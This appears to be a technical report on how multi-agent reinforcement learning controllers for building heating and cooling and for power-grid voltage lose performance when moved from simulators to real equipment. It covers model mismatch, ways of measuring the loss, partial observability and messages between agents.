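# Sim-to-real degradation in multi-agent control of buildings and power grids

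## How groups of controllers are trained in simulators

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several automatic controllers together, by trial and error, in a shared environment. Researchers have applied it to heating and cooling in buildings and to voltage on power grids, where many devices act at once and no single controller sees the whole system. Training usually uses a simulator, a computer program that calculates how the building or grid would respond. The trained controllers then run real equipment, which never behaves exactly as the simulator does. Sim-to-real degradation is the performance they lose when they move from the simulator to real equipment.

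### A building and a feeder

Engineers divide a large building into zones, each small enough for one controller to manage its heating and cooling. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, a four-storey teaching building at the British Columbia Institute of Technology in Canada. Ten air handlers control the temperature of its zones. One supplies six classrooms and an office area. Three dampers set the mix of outdoor air and air returning from those rooms, and a fan draws the mixture through a filter and over heating and cooling coils. The coils carry hot water from a boiler and cold water from a chiller. At the end of the duct, each zone has a box that controls how much of the conditioned air enters.

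The seven zones share one stream of air at one temperature, which may suit a full classroom but be too cold for an empty office. Heat also passes between neighbouring rooms. Each controller's actions therefore change conditions in the other zones, an effect known as coupling.

A distribution feeder, the line that carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses, has a similar structure. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built an open-source test environment from three simulated networks. The smallest has 33 buses (connection points) and six solar installations, whose peak output is 2.5 times peak demand. Voltage normally falls along a feeder as customers draw power, but on a sunny day the flow reverses and voltage rises. Voltage must stay within 5% of its nominal value (0.95 to 1.05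 "per unit").

Each solar installation has an inverter, the device that converts the panels' direct current into alternating current. An inverter can also shift the timing of its current against the voltage, and in doing so it injects or absorbs reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth without delivering net energy, but it moves the voltage. For one customer at the end of one line, Wang, Xu and colleagues give the approximation

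v₀ − v ≈ (R·P + X·Q) / v

where v₀ is the voltage at the near end of the line, v the voltage at the customer, and R and X the line's resistance and reactance. P and Q are the active and reactive power that the customer draws, less what the solar unit produces. Take illustrative values of v₀ = 1 and R = X = 0.04, and a customer who uses 0.5 units of power while generating 2.0. P is then −1.5 and the voltage is about 1.057, over the limit. If the inverter absorbs 0.5 units of reactive power, the voltage falls to about 1.039. The correction has a cost, because losses in the line grow with P² + Q², here by 11%.

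On a real feeder each inverter also shifts the voltage at every other bus, by an amount that shrinks with distance.

### From one learning agent to many

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a controller that chooses its own actions. At each step it takes a measurement, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, usually a neural network. During training, the agent tries actions, some of them partly random, and adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher total reward more likely. Because it learns from the results of its actions, it does not need equations describing the equipment.

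A single agent could in principle control all six inverters, but if each had ten settings, it would have to choose among a million combinations at every step. On the largest of the three test networks, which has 38 inverters, there would be 10³⁸ combinations. The agent would also need every measurement from the whole network in real time. MARL instead gives each inverter or zone its own agent, with a short list of choices and a limited set of measurements. This introduces a new difficulty, because each agent's environment includes the other agents and so keeps changing as they learn.

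The standard mathematical model of a team of controllers is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' current actions. The table lists the model's terms as Wang, Xu and colleagues apply them to the 33-bus feeder.

| Term | Meaning | On the 33-bus feeder |
|---|---|---|
| States | All that bears on what happens next | Every load, the output of every solar unit, the last reactive power of every inverter, and the voltage at every bus |
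| Joint actions | One action from each agent, taken together | Six numbers between −0.8 and 0.8: the share of its available reactive power that each inverter injects (positive) or absorbs (negative) |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given the present state and the joint action | The laws of power flow fix the new voltages, and customers then change their demand at random |
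| Shared reward | One number per step, the same for all agents | Minus the average voltage penalty, minus 0.1 times the average reactive power in use |
| Private observations | What each agent can measure | Readings from the agent's own region of the feeder, with sensor error |
| Discount factor | The weight of a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now | 0.99, with steps of three minutes |

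The team is trained to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and three-minute steps, a voltage violation about three and a half hours away counts half as much as one now.

The same action does not always have the same physical effect. An inverter has a fixed total capacity, and active power uses part of it. Wang, Xu and colleagues sized the inverters 20% above the panels' peak output, so the reactive power available at full sun is little more than half of what is available at night. The need to lower voltage is also greatest at full sun.

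The 33-bus feeder has four regions, and agents in the same region share their readings. The inverter at bus 22 is alone in its region and gets no readings from the other three. An agent can make up for some of what it cannot observe by using a policy network that carries information from past observations forward from step to step. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the model in which the agents' combined observations would reveal the full state. The information an agent lacks is then always somewhere in the team's observations, but the agent cannot access it while running.

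### Training together, acting apart

Most cooperative systems use centralised training with decentralised execution. The agents share information during training, but once in service each acts only on its own observations.

A common arrangement gives each agent two networks. The policy network uses local observations to choose the agent's action. The critic network estimates how much future reward the team can expect, and its inputs may include the observations and actions of every agent. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the policies. When training ends, the engineers discard the critic and install only the policies. Another arrangement, value factorisation, splits an estimate of the team's total reward into one estimate per agent, so that when each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate, the combination is also best for the team. Qu and colleagues work with methods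 of this kind.

In *Scalable Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Building Energy System Control*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 multi-agent studies of building systems, microgrids and related equipment. Of these, 22 used a centralised critic, and the other 12 gave each agent a critic with only local information. Wang, Ren and colleagues warn that in a building where heat flows between rooms, agents trained with local critics can work against each other, with one heating its zone while another cools the zone next door.

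Either way, any coordination among the agents is fixed in their policies when they enter service. An inverter's agent has learned how much to absorb from the way five other agents, which it mostly cannot observe, and the feeder responded in training. If they respond differently in service, the agents have no channel for coordinating a new response.

Training agents on the real system is hard to justify, even though it would avoid sim-to-real degradation, because an untrained agent has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. Wang, Ren and colleagues point out that in a building this makes occupants uncomfortable and risks damaging equipment, and that the seasons limit what the agent can experience in a given month. Of the 34 studies, 31 trained their agents in simulators that encode the physics of the building or energy system, with algorithms that treat the simulator as a black box.

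At each step in the voltage environment, the program reads the next values of load and solar output from stored data, calculates the voltages and the reward, and gives each agent the observations for its region. The agents then act, and the cycle repeats. Every training episode covers half a day of operation and begins with the inverters at random settings. If the agents overload the network, the program returns to the previous state, ends the episode and imposes a reward of −200. A real feeder cannot be reset this way, and its customers could lose supply. Training took between two and a half and four hours and covered about 200 days of simulated operation, judging by the published learning curves.

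### What the simulators compute and omit

An agent trained in this way learns the behaviour of the program, including its errors and simplifications. Those differ between buildings and grids.

EnergyPlus is a widely used program for simulating the energy use of whole buildings. For each zone it keeps an account of heat. Big Ladder Software's *Basis for the Zone and Air System Integration*, a reference text for the program, gives the balance, which in words is:

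rate of change of heat stored in the zone air = heat from people, lights and equipment + heat from walls and other surfaces + heat in air from other zones + heat in air leaking from outdoors + heat from the air system

The program solves this equation at each time step to find the zone's temperature. Much simpler models are also in use. The most basic one that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues present has one heat store per zone and one heat path to the outdoors. In a simulator made of copies of that model, no heat would flow between rooms, so agents trained in it could not learn to account for that flow.

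The heat balance is one of EnergyPlus's strengths. Its treatment of control is weaker, according to *Spawn* (Wetter, Benne and colleagues, 2023), which presents a successor that connects EnergyPlus to more detailed models of equipment. To control a cooling coil, EnergyPlus first adds up the heat that will enter the zone during the time step and works out how warm the zone would become. If the result is above the target, the program infers that the cooling must have run, calculates how much cooling would have removed the excess, and recalculates the temperature. A real controller can't know how much heat will enter in the coming minutes, so it measures the temperature and reacts to the error. The U.S. Department of Energy (2023) likewise described EnergyPlus's approach as idealising both control and the behaviour of the equipment. The idealisation has limits, since EnergyPlus does check how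 much heating or cooling the air system can supply and corrects the zone temperature if the supply falls short.

Other simplifications come from the simulator's settings and inputs. According to DesignBuilder's *Air Temperature Distribution*, EnergyPlus by default treats the air in a zone as fully mixed, with one temperature throughout. In a real room, the temperature reading depends on where the sensor is. Simulated occupants also tend to follow a timetable. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) trains agents on an EnergyPlus model of eight zones at a research site in Morocco, using schedules for occupants, lighting and appliances that divide the day into four blocks.

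A power-flow simulator only calculates the voltages at which the whole network balances, given the power that enters and leaves at every bus. It starts with a guess and refines it until the equations agree. The result is a steady state, and the simulator leaves out the transition from one steady state to the next. Wang, Xu and colleagues assume that this transition takes far less time than the three minutes between actions, which is probably reasonable for a simple feeder. But because the transition is left out, an oscillation lasting a few seconds between two inverters cannot appear in training, whatever the policies do.

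The answer also depends on R and X for every line, which Wang, Xu and colleagues note may be significantly uncertain on real networks. Their own test feeder combines a standard network layout with modified Portuguese records of demand and Belgian records of solar output, interpolated to three-minute steps. All the panels in a region have the same output profile, so the simulation never includes a cloud that shades one panel but not its neighbour.

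### Targets and the loops that follow them

How much these omissions matter depends partly on which layer of a building's control system the agent operates. Supervisory control sets targets, such as a room temperature of 21 °C or a supply-air temperature of 13 °C, and may revise them every several minutes or longer. Local control follows those targets, often with a PID controller, which adjusts a valve or damper according to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. According to typical figures cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, PI control, which omits the rate of change, keeps a room's temperature variation below about 1.1 °C, and PID control can keep it below about 0.3 °C.

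A learning agent can replace the local control loop or supervise it by changing its setpoint. A supervisory agent is easier to install because it needs only permission to change the setpoint, and the existing controls stay in place. Some simulators also separate these two levels. *An Online Machine Learning Multi-resolution Optimization Framework for Energy System Design* (2026) uses a plant model that includes the local loops and takes the supervisory targets as inputs, so an optimiser can vary the targets while the loops operate as usual.

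Inverters also have a local control layer. Under droop control, an inverter responds only to its own voltage, absorbing more reactive power the further that voltage rises above a reference value and injecting more the further it falls below. The agents of Wang, Xu and colleagues set reactive power directly instead of using this rule. The researchers also describe an earlier design in which agents chose a reference voltage and an inner loop tracked it.

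A local control loop can compensate for some of a simulator's errors when the agent only sets the loop's target. If a valve passes less water than the model predicts, the loop opens it further and the room still reaches its target. An agent that controls the valve or inverter directly doesn't get this compensation. But an agent that uses a local loop depends on it being as fast and accurate as it was in the simulator, and the idealised control in EnergyPlus overstates both.

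### The cascade claim

Simulator errors also affect a single learning controller, but Qu and colleagues argue that the errors pose a greater risk to a team, because partial observability and coupling between agents "can cause small mismatches to cascade into coordination failures". Later sections trace the origin of this claim and test it.

If the reactance of the feeder's lines were 50% higher than in the simulator, each inverter's correction would move the voltage further than it did in training. An agent in another region would detect the shift in its own voltage but not the cause, and would respond as it learned to, with a correction that is also too strong. That correction would in turn disturb the first agent's voltage. The definition of a Dec-POMDP allows these corrections either to grow until the inverters are working against each other or to fade within a few steps, leaving the voltage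 slightly off target.

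## Model mismatch and how the loss is measured

Model mismatch is any difference between the simulator and the deployed system that changes the effects of an action or what an agent observes. One example is a feeder whose lines have 50% more reactance than in the simulator. An error in the simulated length of a duct counts only if it changes the air that reaches a room or a reading that an agent receives.

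### Where mismatches enter

The table sorts mismatches by the point at which they enter.

| Kind of mismatch | Example in a building | Example on a feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters | Walls lose heat faster than the model assumes | A line has more reactance than the utility's records show |
| Missing dynamics | Moisture spreads from a bathroom into other rooms | Two inverters oscillate for a few seconds between steady states |
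| Sensor error | A temperature sensor in direct sun reads high | A voltage meter reads 1% low |
| Actuator delay or an extra control layer | A valve takes two minutes to open, or a thermostat stops the heating early | An inverter's own protection limits the reactive power that its agent requested |
| Communication loss | A wireless relay misses a command | An agent receives a reading that is several minutes old |
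| Unforeseen weather or occupants | Sunshine overheats a room with large windows | An electric car leaves hours earlier than its owner said it would |
| Faults | A valve sticks | An inverter shuts down |
| Drift after deployment | Insulation ages, or the owner replaces the windows | Customers install more solar panels |

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) uses four coarser categories: observation, action, transition (how the state changes) and reward. A sensor error belongs under observation, and a wrong reactance under transition. Communication loss can belong under observation or action, since a network may lose either a reading or a command.

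Many of these mismatches can occur in a single house. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a digital twin, a simulator fitted to one particular building, and then ran it in the real, occupied house. Every 30 minutes the agent set the temperature of the water from a heat pump and the positions of the underfloor heating valves. The trial had only one agent, so it couldn't reveal coordination failures, but it exposed much that the simulator had left out. The relays that moved the valves relied on Wi-Fi, which the usual metal enclosure weakens. A relay that lost its connection could leave a valve in the wrong position until the next decision. The house had no sensors for two quantities that the agent had observed in simulation, so the researchers had to retrain it without them. Outdoor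 humidity and sunshine differed from the simulator's weather file. Indoor humidity jumped when someone showered and left the bathroom door open, and the researchers extended the building model to carry moisture between rooms.

The valves also took one to two minutes to move, whereas the simulated valves moved at once. Manjavacas and colleagues considered this delay negligible because decisions were half an hour apart. It lasted at most a fifteenth of that interval. Delays do more damage when they are long compared with the time between decisions. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control traffic signals in one simulator and tested them in a second, adding one kind of mismatch at a time. Among the mismatches whose effects were measured by travel time, delayed actions caused the largest median loss. The agents made a decision every 10 seconds and the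 delays lasted 20 to 60 seconds, so each command took effect two to six decisions late.

An extra control layer can distort what an agent learns as well as what it does. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) describes a month-long test of a learning controller in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller learned from the house's past data instead of a simulator, and it could influence the heat pump only by changing the thermostat's setpoint. It used the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump, while the thermostat used its own, coarser sensor and often stopped the heating earlier than the controller had predicted. The house then used less energy than predicted, and the controller, which was still learning, received biased data about the effects of its actions. But as a local control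 loop, a thermostat can also compensate for a model's errors.

### Three measures of loss

Papers use the phrase "sim-to-real gap" for different quantities. Let S(π) be the performance of a policy π in the simulator and R(π) its performance on the real system, with higher values better. For a team, π stands for all the agents' policies together. Let π* be the best possible policy for the real system and b the baseline controller, the conventional controller against which engineers compare the learned one. Then:

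forecast error = S(π) − R(π)

shortfall = R(π*) − R(π)

gain over the baseline = R(π) − R(b)

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the forecast error, while *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) defines it as the shortfall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in mobile networks, points out that the best policy for a real system is generally unavailable. Researchers therefore measure against the strongest policy or baseline they have. If they use the baseline controller, the "gap" is the gain over the baseline with its sign reversed.

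Suppose a building's conventional controls use 100 units of energy a month, both in the simulator and in reality. A team of agents uses 80 units in the simulator, a saving of 20%, but 92 in the real building, a saving of 8%. The best possible policy for that building would use 88, a saving of 12%. The forecast error is 12 percentage points, but the shortfall, which is the loss caused by training on an inaccurate model, is only 4. The other 8 points are savings that no controller could have achieved in that building. The agents still beat the conventional controls, though perhaps not by enough to pay for the installation.

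A forecast saving can also be wrong because the baseline performs differently in the building. Suppose the agents use 80 units there, exactly as in the simulator, but the conventional controls use 87 instead of the simulated 100 because a technician has tuned them well. The saving again falls from 20% to about 8%, even though the agents perform as well as they did in the simulator. A percentage saving therefore can't show how much performance the agents lost unless the study also reports what the baseline used in both the simulator and the building.

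The forecast error matters for deciding whether to trust a simulator's predictions, and the gain over the baseline matters for deciding whether to install the agents. The cascade claim is about the shortfall, because if small mismatches make agents work against each other, the team must do worse than a team suited to the real building would. A large forecast error alone is not evidence of this.

The shortfall is also the hardest of these quantities to measure. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes an inexpensive physical test platform for connected devices, on which researchers could train an agent directly and compare it with one trained in simulation. The simulator-trained agent failed almost completely on the platform, with normalised scores below 0.03. Such a comparison is rarely possible in an occupied building or on a live feeder, because it would require training an agent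 there.

Part of a shortfall may also come from imperfect training. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that, in simulation, an agent trained by Silvestri and colleagues used 29% more energy than an idealised form of model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the building. Both controlled temperature equally well. In the worked example, the wrong model accounts for all 4 points only if the same training on an accurate model would have reached the 12% saving.

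The gain over the baseline is easier to measure, but the result depends on what the comparison holds constant. In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues found that the learning controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint (95% confidence interval about 3% to 38%) after correcting for outdoor temperature. Some of that saving came from keeping the house cooler, at an average of 18.3 °C against 19.9 °C under the baseline. Correcting instead for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature reduced the estimated saving to 8.0%.

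### Losses with other causes

A controller can perform badly in service for reasons unrelated to the simulator's accuracy. One is a badly chosen reward, which produces bad behaviour in the training simulator too. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in simulated small offices learned to switch off the heating and cooling when the reward heavily weighted energy savings. In the Indiana house, the controller met its temperature target, but the target was wrong. Occupants twice reported discomfort when the indoor temperature was 18 °C, which matched the preference they had stated for that time.

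Liu et al. and Al Rafi et al. both count a difference in reward as a kind of sim-to-real gap. This report treats it separately because a more accurate model of the building would not correct it. In Al Rafi et al., the real objective included carbon dioxide emissions and near-collisions, which the training simulator could not calculate, so the researchers measured the gap by comparing each agent with one trained on the real objective. This comparison measures shortfall, using the specially trained agent as a stand-in for the best policy.

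Overfitting to the training weather is another cause. An overfitted agent does badly in the same simulator when researchers run it on a different but ordinary year of weather, so they can detect the problem before testing the agent in a real building. Weather counts as a mismatch when the simulator's weather differs in kind from the site's, as humidity and sunshine did in the underfloor heating trial.

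Attacks can enter at the same points as mismatches. An attacker falsifying a voltage reading, for example, would choose the value that does the most harm. Tests with random sensor noise therefore give little guidance on how a team of agents would cope with an attack.

A stuck valve is harder to classify. It is a mismatch if the simulator's valves always move. Suppose it sticks shut and the room gets cold. The forecast error is large, but the shortfall is zero if no policy could have warmed the room, since the baseline controller would have failed too. There is a shortfall if agents in the neighbouring rooms could have kept it warm through the walls but did not. If the simulator had included stuck valves about as often as they occur in practice, there would be no mismatch, only a fault that the agents might be unable to detect.

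A tenant's thermostat change could belong in more than one category. If the setpoint varied during training, the new setting is an ordinary input, but if it never varied, nothing in training would have taught the agent to respond to it. Manjavacas and colleagues found that occupants made repeated adjustments when the slow underfloor heating did not react at once. These adjustments could counteract the agent's decisions, and they made it hard to separate the agent's effect on the house from the occupants'. The reward itself is at fault, however, if the tenant turns up the heat because the room feels cold at exactly the temperature the reward treats as ideal.

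### The nine challenges and later benchmarks

*Real-world challenges for multi-agent reinforcement learning in grid-interactive buildings* (Nweye, Nagy and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to organise these problems. It adapts a general list of nine challenges for reinforcement learning, by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, to buildings that adjust their electricity use to the needs of the grid.

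Building2Building, published five years later, is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing methods. It uses EnergyPlus to simulate 6,000 buildings of six types, from single-zone houses to offices with 15 controlled zones. The table shows which of the nine challenges its tasks vary.

| Challenge in the 2021 list | Does Building2Building vary it? |
|---|---|
| Learning on a live system from limited data | No separate task |
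| Delays in actuators, sensors or feedback | In part: building size and insulation affect how slowly rooms respond, but sensors and actuators have no adjustable delay |
| Large numbers of measurements and actions | Yes: from 2 to 36 actions |
| Constraints that a controller should rarely or never violate | No: discomfort only lowers the reward |
| Partial observability, or a system that changes | In part: climate and construction vary, but sensor noise and missing data do not |
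| Several objectives, or poorly specified ones | Yes: with or without an energy penalty, and with three kinds of temperature target |
| Decisions that must come quickly | No |
| Learning from the records of another controller | No separate task |
| Policies that building operators can understand | No |

Building2Building also changes the set of actuators between training and testing in some tasks, which the 2021 list does not treat as a separate challenge. In these tasks, an agent trained to control only air flow must also control the temperature of the supply air during testing.

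The benchmark is strongest on differences between buildings and weakest on failures of sensors, actuators and networks, which caused much of the trouble in the two houses. It also gives each building a single policy that controls all the equipment, so it can't test whether separate agents coordinate.

Taboga and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated medium-sized offices and tested each one in the building it was trained on. In winter, with a constant temperature target and no energy penalty, the agents did worse than a well-tuned conventional controller in all eight, so a learned controller can lose to the baseline even without a mismatch between training and use. Under the same conditions, agents for single-family houses beat the conventional controller in all eight cases. Agents trained on many houses and tested on 100 new ones kept the temperature near its target in most of them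 but failed in a few.

Nweye and colleagues tested one challenge, learning from another controller's records, with nine buildings in the CityLearn simulator. Agents that shared information did no better than agents that did not. This result is weak evidence about coordination between rooms, because the version of CityLearn they used took the buildings' heating and cooling demands from earlier simulations and met them whatever the agents did. The agents decided only when to store and release energy, so a bad decision could raise peak electricity demand but could not leave occupants cold.

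### How much each kind of test can show

The easiest test is to run the agents in a perturbed copy of the training simulator. Manjavacas and colleagues did this by making the simulated walls conduct 10% to 20% more heat and adding air leaks, among other changes. The agents kept the rooms comfortable but used more energy. Such a test covers only the types and sizes of change that researchers choose, and it leaves the simulator's other simplifications in place. For example, a steady-state feeder model still can't simulate oscillations after its reactances are changed.

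Testing a policy in a second simulator gives better evidence than testing it only in the first, because it can show that the policy depends on a quirk of the first. This is particularly true if a different team wrote the second simulator. But two simulators may make the same simplification. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tests its controllers in Grid2Op, a transmission grid simulator. Grid2Op calculates steady-state power flow, so it leaves out transients, as any other steady-state simulator would.

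A second simulator is most useful for separating the causes of a performance loss. Before Al Rafi and colleagues introduced any mismatch, they adjusted their two traffic simulators until a policy trained in one produced nearly the same travel times in the other. They could then attribute any further loss to the mismatch they added. The size of that loss still depended on the delays and sensor failures they chose, which may be more or less severe than those on real roads.

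A test that uses real data can still be a simulation. *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (Fonseca, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of agents cut peak demand by 9% and energy costs by about 5% in a community of four houses. The abstract describes these as results from an operating community, but according to the results section, the system had not yet run there. The agents controlled simulated batteries and car chargers, using a year and a half of records from the houses. Those records contain real communication dropouts and timing errors, which is an advantage over invented data, but they can't show how residents would react to what the agents do.

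Only a physical trial includes the mismatches that nobody thought to simulate, such as the open bathroom door. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for building control had tried their controller in a real building. In 2025, Fonseca and colleagues knew of no multi-agent system that had been tried in one.

Physical trials also have weaknesses, since the weather never repeats and several mismatches act at once. Some also lack a measured baseline. Mulayim and colleagues list a 2020 trial in a Tennessee house whose cost savings of 11% to 21% were relative to a simulated baseline. Manjavacas and colleagues compared their agent with conventional controllers only in the digital twin, partly because heat stored in the floor would have carried over from one controller to the next. Their physical trial shows that the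 agent kept the rooms comfortable during a mild late winter and early spring, but not how much energy it saved.

The paper describes the agent as having transferred to the real system without further training (zero-shot deployment). That is accurate for the final version, but by then the researchers had changed the simulator's humidity, sunshine and moisture to match measurements from the house. The result is good evidence of transfer from a simulator already corrected on site. An agent trained in an uncorrected simulator might do worse.

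## Partial observability: what an agent cannot tell from its own sensors

A system is partially observable to an agent when the agent's measurements do not determine the system's state. Most agents in a team face this problem. For example, a room's controller may measure the room's temperature and the airflow from the duct, but not the state of the upstream filter or the positions of the dampers in adjacent rooms.

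### Inference from history

An agent can infer some of what it cannot measure from its past measurements. For example, if a room keeps cooling while its heating runs at full power, someone has probably opened a window. A recurrent policy network, which carries information from one step to the next, can learn such patterns because training adjusts it to retain information that helped earn reward. Qu and colleagues use recurrent networks for building control and, during training, give each one eight steps to set up its memory before its output counts.

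In a team, the hidden conditions include the other agents' behaviour. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) explains that a single agent only has to estimate the state, while an agent in a team must also predict what its teammates will do.

The network learns these estimates from how often each hidden condition accompanied each pattern of measurements in the simulator and from how the other agents behaved there, not from the physics of air or electricity. If those frequencies differ in the real building, the same measurements still produce the same actions.

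Agents may also learn to coordinate without inferring anything. Tessera and colleagues tested this with a simple simulated game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions. Each agent observes only what its two neighbours did last. Recurrent agents that had trained together scored 9.97, close to the maximum, but agents with no observations still scored about 9. They had settled on fixed habits that made them easy to predict. When the researchers replaced two agents with partners that followed fixed rules, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. Recurrent agents could learn to infer their partners' behaviour, but only when they trained with partners whose starting point varied. In a building, a changed partner might be an ordinary thermostat that replaces a failed agent.

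A good score on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that agents can infer hidden conditions. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory on 37 simulated tasks, mostly games and robot movement. Only 43% of the tasks required memory for a high score.

### When one reading has two meanings

State aliasing occurs when two states produce identical observations but require different actions. Suppose a room's agent measures low airflow. It should open its damper wider if the neighbouring rooms' dampers are closed, but wait if they are open, because opening its own wider would take air from rooms that need it. The table gives illustrative figures for a simulator and for a real building with a clogged filter.

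| | Simulator | Building with clogged filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' dampers are open | 20% of the time | 20% of the time |
| Chance of low airflow if they are open | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance of low airflow if they are closed | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Low airflow overall | 20% of the time | 58% of the time |
| Chance that they are open, given low airflow | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. In the simulator, it is

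(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.8

and in the building it is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.31

The best policy in the simulator is to wait whenever airflow is low, which is wrong in 4% of all time steps. In the building, the policy still acts as if the probability were 0.8, so it waits at every low reading and is wrong in 40% of time steps. A policy suited to the building would open the damper wider at each low reading and be wrong in 18%. If all wrong actions are equally bad, the mismatch accounts for 22 of the 40 percentage points. The other 18 come from the missing measurement and would remain even with a perfect simulator.

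These figures assume the neighbours behave as they did in training. If the neighbours' agents use the same policy, they will also wait when airflow is low, and their dampers will be open less often. The correct probability would then be even lower, and every room could stay short of air while its agent waited for the others.

### What memory, sensors and forecasts add

Memory can make this error worse. Suppose the agent takes a second reading before any damper moves, and the two readings are independent given the damper positions. After two low readings, the agent estimates the probability of open dampers at 0.98, which is correct in the simulator, but in the building the probability is only 0.45.

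A longer memory could reveal the clogged filter. Over 20 readings, spaced widely enough for the neighbours' dampers to move in between, about four should be low with a clean filter and about 12 with a clogged one. But the agent can learn to link a high count to a clogged filter only if some of its training runs included clogged filters. Its memory must also cover enough damper changes. Eight consecutive steps might include only one or two, too few to distinguish a clogged filter from a busy afternoon.

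A pressure gauge across the filter would detect the clog directly, since a clogged filter causes a larger drop in pressure. An agent trained to use the gauge would open its damper wider when the filter was clogged, which would cut wrong actions from 40% to 18% of time steps. This also requires training runs in which the simulated filter clogs. Otherwise the gauge always shows about the same value and the agent learns nothing from it. A gauge can also fail, and an 18-zone building trial, covered later, had both sensor and network failures.

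Forecasts improve the agent's starting estimate. Suppose a timetable shows when the neighbouring classrooms are in use, and that their dampers are open 60% of the time during classes and 10% otherwise. If classes take up a fifth of the time, the average is still 20%. When airflow is low in the simulator, the probability that the dampers are open is now 0.96 during a class and 0.64 at other times. In the building with the clogged filter, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.17. The timetable helps during classes, when waiting is usually right in both places. Outside classes, the agent still waits when it should not, because the timetable contains no information about the filter. Forecasts can also be wrong. If the simulator takes its "forecast" from the same weather file that it later plays back, the forecast is always right in training, and the agent has no reason to learn to allow for forecast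 errors.

### Messages between agents

A message giving the positions of the neighbours' dampers would remove the ambiguity, and the agent would no longer need to estimate anything from airflow. The best physical evidence that messages help comes from a power grid. In *Fully Distributed Peer-to-Peer Optimal Voltage Control with Minimal Model Requirements*, Ortmann, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) tested three inverters on a real 400-volt feeder at the Technical University of Denmark. Two belonged to solar arrays and the third to a battery at the far end, which fed in 10 kW over a weak cable. The controllers followed fixed rules and were not trained in a simulator, so the test separates the effect of missing information from the effect of training on an inaccurate model.

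The researchers first used droop control, in which each inverter responds only to its own voltage. The battery's inverter measured an overvoltage and absorbed as much reactive power as it could, but its voltage stayed too high. The solar inverters measured no overvoltage, so they did not help. At one point, one of them injected reactive power, which raised the battery's voltage further. Its rule calls for this only when its own voltage is below 0.99 per unit. It would have measured the same voltage if the battery had had no problem, so this is an example of state aliasing on real equipment.

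The researchers then let neighbouring inverters exchange messages. When the battery's inverter reached its limit, it sent its neighbour a number that grew while the overvoltage lasted, and the neighbour began to absorb reactive power. When that inverter also reached its limit, it signalled the next one in the same way. This brought all the voltages within limits. Ortmann and colleagues had arranged the feeder to produce this problem, so the test shows that local control can fail, but not how often it does on ordinary feeders.

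*The value of communication in the voltage regulation problem*, by Cavraro, Bolognani and colleagues, proves that a broad class of rules using only an inverter's own voltage and present output can fail however well they are tuned. In the paper's example, one generator sits near the substation and another at the far end of the line, with a heavy load between them. With voltage limits of 5% either side of 1.00, the far voltage is at least 0.05 below the near one, so the near generator must hold its own voltage at 1.00 or above to keep the far one at the lower limit of 0.95. But every rule in the class injects nothing at a voltage of 1.00, so the far voltage settles too low even though the generators have enough capacity to correct it. The proof does not cover a learned policy that uses memory or other measurements, or one that has learned in training that its bus needs to run slightly high.

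Agents can share only what at least one of them has measured. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) reports simulations in which control improved as more controllers communicated. Even when all of them communicated, they performed worse than a central optimiser with data from the whole network, partly because they had no information about the buses without controllers. Likewise, if no agent in a building has a gauge on the filter, the agents can share every observation and still not know that the filter is clogged. Qu and colleagues' assumption that the combined observations reveal the full state would be false in that building.

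The communication links are a further weakness. Magnússon, Qu and colleagues note in *Voltage Control Using Limited Communication* (2017) that communication is less reliable and less widespread on distribution grids than on transmission grids. They designed a controller in which neighbours exchange only a few bits at each step, and tested it in simulation. In the Danish test, each inverter waited for data from all its neighbours before continuing its calculation, so one neighbour that failed to send data could have delayed the others.

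An agent trained with perfectly reliable messages may do worse after a failure than one trained without messages. For example, suppose the link freezes while reporting closed dampers in the room with a clean filter. The agent has learned to rely on the message, so it opens its own damper wider at every low reading and is wrong 80% of the time. An agent trained without messages would wait and be wrong 20% of the time. To guard against this, engineers can include lost and frozen messages in training and give the agent the age of each message.

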